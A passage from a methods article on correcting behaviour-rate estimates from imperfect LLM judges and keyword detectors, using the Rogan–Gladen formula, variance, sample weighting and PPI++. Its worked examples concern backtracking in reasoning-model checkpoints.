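$$p = \theta \times \text{Se} + (1 - \theta)(1 - \text{Sp})$$

Collecting the terms that contain $\theta$ gives

$$p = \theta(\text{Se} + \text{Sp} - 1) + (1 - \text{Sp})$$

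and solving for $\theta$ gives the correction:

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{Sp} - 1}{\text{Se} + \text{Sp} - 1}$$

In the example above, sensitivity is 60% and specificity is 94.7%, so the formula corrects an observed rate of 8% to 5%. The weighted sample already gave that answer, but the formula becomes useful when researchers apply the error rates to unlabelled text. Precision would be a poor choice for this because it changes with how common the behaviour is. Sensitivity and specificity can stay the same when that changes, although this isn't guaranteed.

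### Why a weak detector magnifies noise

For *Inherited, Not Invented*, researchers inserted words such as "Wait," after correct steps, and the paper's main judge model decided whether the model being tested then revised the step. A panel labelled 40 of these passages. The paper reports a sensitivity of 26.8% and a specificity of 93.9% for the judge on this task, so the denominator of the formula is 0.268 + 0.939 − 1 = 0.207.

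| Observed rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | −5% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 15% | 43% |
| 30% | 115% |

Dividing by 0.207 multiplies everything, including random error, by about 4.8, so an observed difference of 5 percentage points becomes a difference of 24. Small mistakes in the error rates can also change the result a lot. An observed 10% is corrected to 19%, but it would become 11% if the true specificity were 92%, and 26% if it were 96%.

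Corrected rates below zero or above 100% are impossible, so they indicate that the sample was too small or that the error rates do not fit the text. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity for one catalogue was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a classifier to find similar pairs among items from different reviewers, replaces negative results with zero. This is reasonable for a slightly negative estimate, but readers should also see the uncorrected result.

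Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an approximate variance for the corrected rate:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{\text{Sp}(1-\text{Sp})}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{\text{Se}(1-\text{Se})}{m_1}}{(\text{Se} + \text{Sp} - 1)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of automatically labelled units, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of human-labelled units without and with the behaviour. Running the detector on more text reduces only the first term. When the behaviour is rare, most of the remaining uncertainty usually comes from estimating specificity, so extra human labels help most on units without the behaviour. Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot of about ten labels of each kind to decide how to divide the other labels between the two.

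*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* accounts for the uncertainty by simulation. In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers resampled the study's 82 papers, drew new values for sensitivity and specificity from their sampling distributions, and recalculated the corrected rate. For reasoning traces, researchers would resample problems instead of papers.

### A sample balanced by the judge's own labels

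The figures of 26.8% and 93.9% illustrate the arithmetic but are unsuitable for correcting other counts. The researchers chose the 40 passages to balance the judge's positive and negative labels, which makes the raw error rates in the sample misleading.

Suppose a judge flags 100 of 1,000 passages. Readers label 20 passages from each group and find revisions in 16 of the flagged ones and 4 of the unflagged ones.

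| | Unweighted sample | Weighted to all 1,000 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 16 of 20 (80%) | 80 of 260 (31%) |
| Specificity | 16 of 20 (80%) | 720 of 740 (97%) |

The unweighted sample greatly overstates sensitivity because it includes one in 5 flagged passages but only about one in 45 unflagged ones. Weighting removes this bias, but the estimate is still very imprecise. One more revision among the 20 sampled unflagged passages would lower the weighted sensitivity from 31% to 26%, and one fewer would raise it to 37%.

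The published 26.8% cannot be a simple share of 40 or fewer passages, so the researchers probably weighted their sample. The figure still rests on very few labels and comes from passages with inserted words rather than ordinary traces.

### When the errors change between checkpoints

In the next example, the behaviour becomes twice as common during training, while the detector makes fewer false alarms at the later checkpoint.

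| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 10% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 60% |
| Specificity | 80% | 95% |
| Observed rate | 24% | 16% |
| Corrected with pooled error rates | 23.5% | 6.5% |
| Corrected with each checkpoint's own rates | 10% | 20% |

The observed rate falls by a third although the true rate doubles. Pooling equal samples from the two checkpoints gives a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of about 87%. The pooled correction correctly estimates the average of the two rates at 15%, but it makes the false decline steeper. No pooled correction could reverse the decline, because the formula subtracts the same number from both observed rates and divides both by the same positive number, which keeps them in the same order.

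A change in error rates can also create a trend in the observed rate when the true rate is constant. If the true rate stayed at 10% and sensitivity at 60%, a fall in specificity from 95% to 90% would raise the observed rate from 10.5% to 15%.

Something like the first case happened in *Inherited, Not Invented*. The human panel's estimate for OLMo-3 rose from 1.3% to 15.9%, but the main judge's rate for the same weighted sentences fell from 26.0% to 12.9%. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that the judge wrongly flagged at least 25% of the non-revising sentences from the base model and at most 15% of those from the late checkpoint. A second judge's rate rose from 1.5% to 12.9%, close to the panel's result. Its overall agreement with the panel was only a little better than the main judge's (κ = 0.71, against 0.64), so a respectable kappa does not guarantee that a judge will get the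 trend right.

Correcting the main judge's figures with the error rates from the 40 passages would produce a fall from 96% to 33%, which is further from the panel's labels than the uncorrected figures are.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same problem when comparing two models' accuracy on biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33.0 points behind, with an interval from 49.3 to 19.4 points behind, which excluded the true difference. Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval that included the true difference, but it ran from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead.

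Fiedler recommends reporting $J = \text{Se} + \text{Sp} - 1$, the denominator of the correction, for each model, along with the difference between models. A large difference is a clear warning against using the same error rates for both models, but a small difference is not enough to justify doing so. A detector with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity has the same $J$ as one with 70% sensitivity and 80% specificity, yet the second makes twice as many false alarms. Researchers should therefore also compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

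Marker detectors are especially prone to this problem because a model may switch from "wait" to "however", fall into loops or start chaining markers, and each change alters the detector's errors.

### Combining a few human labels with many automatic ones

Prediction-powered inference uses human labels to measure the detector's average error, without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Suppose readers label a random sample of 400 sentences from a checkpoint and find that 14% backtrack, while the detector flags 11% of the same sentences. The detector's rate is 3 points too low on the sample, so if it flags 10% of all the checkpoint's sentences, the corrected estimate is 13%.

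A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the automatic labels count:

$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y} + \lambda(\hat{p}_{\text{all}} - \hat{p}_{\text{sample}})$$

$\bar{Y}$ is the rate that readers found in the sample, and the two $\hat{p}$ terms are the detector's rates in the full set and in the sample. The formula gives 13% with $\lambda = 1$, as before, and 14% with $\lambda = 0$, which leaves out the detector. The method sets $\lambda$ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a weak detector gets little weight.

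Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance in large samples than the Rogan–Gladen correction. The next table applies their formulas to two detectors that each flag 10% of a very large set of sentences, with 400 randomly chosen sentences labelled by hand. The weak detector has the error rates from the 40 passages. The strong detector has the 87.1% sensitivity and 96.8% specificity of the classifier in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*.

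| | Weak detector | Strong detector |
|---|---|---|
| Implied true rate | 19% | 8% |
| Standard error, human labels alone | 2.0 points | 1.4 points |
| Standard error, Rogan–Gladen | 7.0 points | 1.2 points |
| Standard error, PPI++ | 1.9 points | 0.9 points |

With the weak detector, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a much worse estimate than the 400 human labels alone. PPI++ avoids this problem but hardly improves on the human labels. With the strong detector, PPI++ reduces the error by about a third, which is more than doubling the number of human labels would achieve.

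Lee and colleagues still prefer Rogan–Gladen when the behaviour is more common in the new text than in the labelled sample. The correction stays valid if the judge's errors depend only on whether the behaviour is present, while prediction-powered inference can become biased. But Fiedler shows that PPI++ with labels borrowed from another model requires the same assumption and reduces to the Rogan–Gladen formula. Borrowed labels reduce the need for new ones only if the error rates are stable, and researchers need some new labels to check that.

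Labeling a sample from each checkpoint is therefore safer when comparing checkpoints. The weighted estimate in the first example already combines human and automatic labels, much as PPI++ does. Neither method can be relied on to correct for a very poor judge. In Fiedler's biology example, PPI++ correctly found that Gemma was ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, and its interval did not include the true lead of 4.8.

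### Choosing a detector for the purpose

| Purpose | Suitable detector | Minimum report |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap screening of many models | Fixed keyword list | Full list and matching rule; prompt, temperature and length limit; markers per response and per 1,000 tokens; average length; the base model's rate under the same settings |
| Locating candidate steps | Broad keyword list, then a judge or a reader | All of the above; precision of the final selection; recall estimated from unflagged text; how many candidates come from the base model |
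| Comparing checkpoints | The same detector throughout, with human labels from each checkpoint | Sensitivity and specificity at each checkpoint; observed and corrected rates with intervals, starting with the base model |
| Claims about behaviour | Human labels, with automatic ones to add precision | Written definition; agreement between independent readers; rates for the base and trained models, including unmarked cases; what the revisions changed |

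False positives and false negatives can offset each other in an overall rate, but not when someone uses the labels to find individual cases. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which left the overall rate only 4 points too low but mislabeled 24 cases.

Locating steps also requires a choice between precision and recall. A researcher who wants 50 clear examples of backtracking to study a model's internals can use a strict rule and discard doubtful cases. This is a problem if the examples are supposed to represent all backtracking, because a strict rule will select the most conventionally worded ones, and any finding may apply only to those.

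If labelling every checkpoint is impractical, researchers can label outputs from the base model, the final model and any checkpoint where the count changes sharply, and leave the rates in between uncorrected. A team that cannot label any text can still use a text search to measure how often the base model writes each marker, and should describe any later increase as a change in wording.
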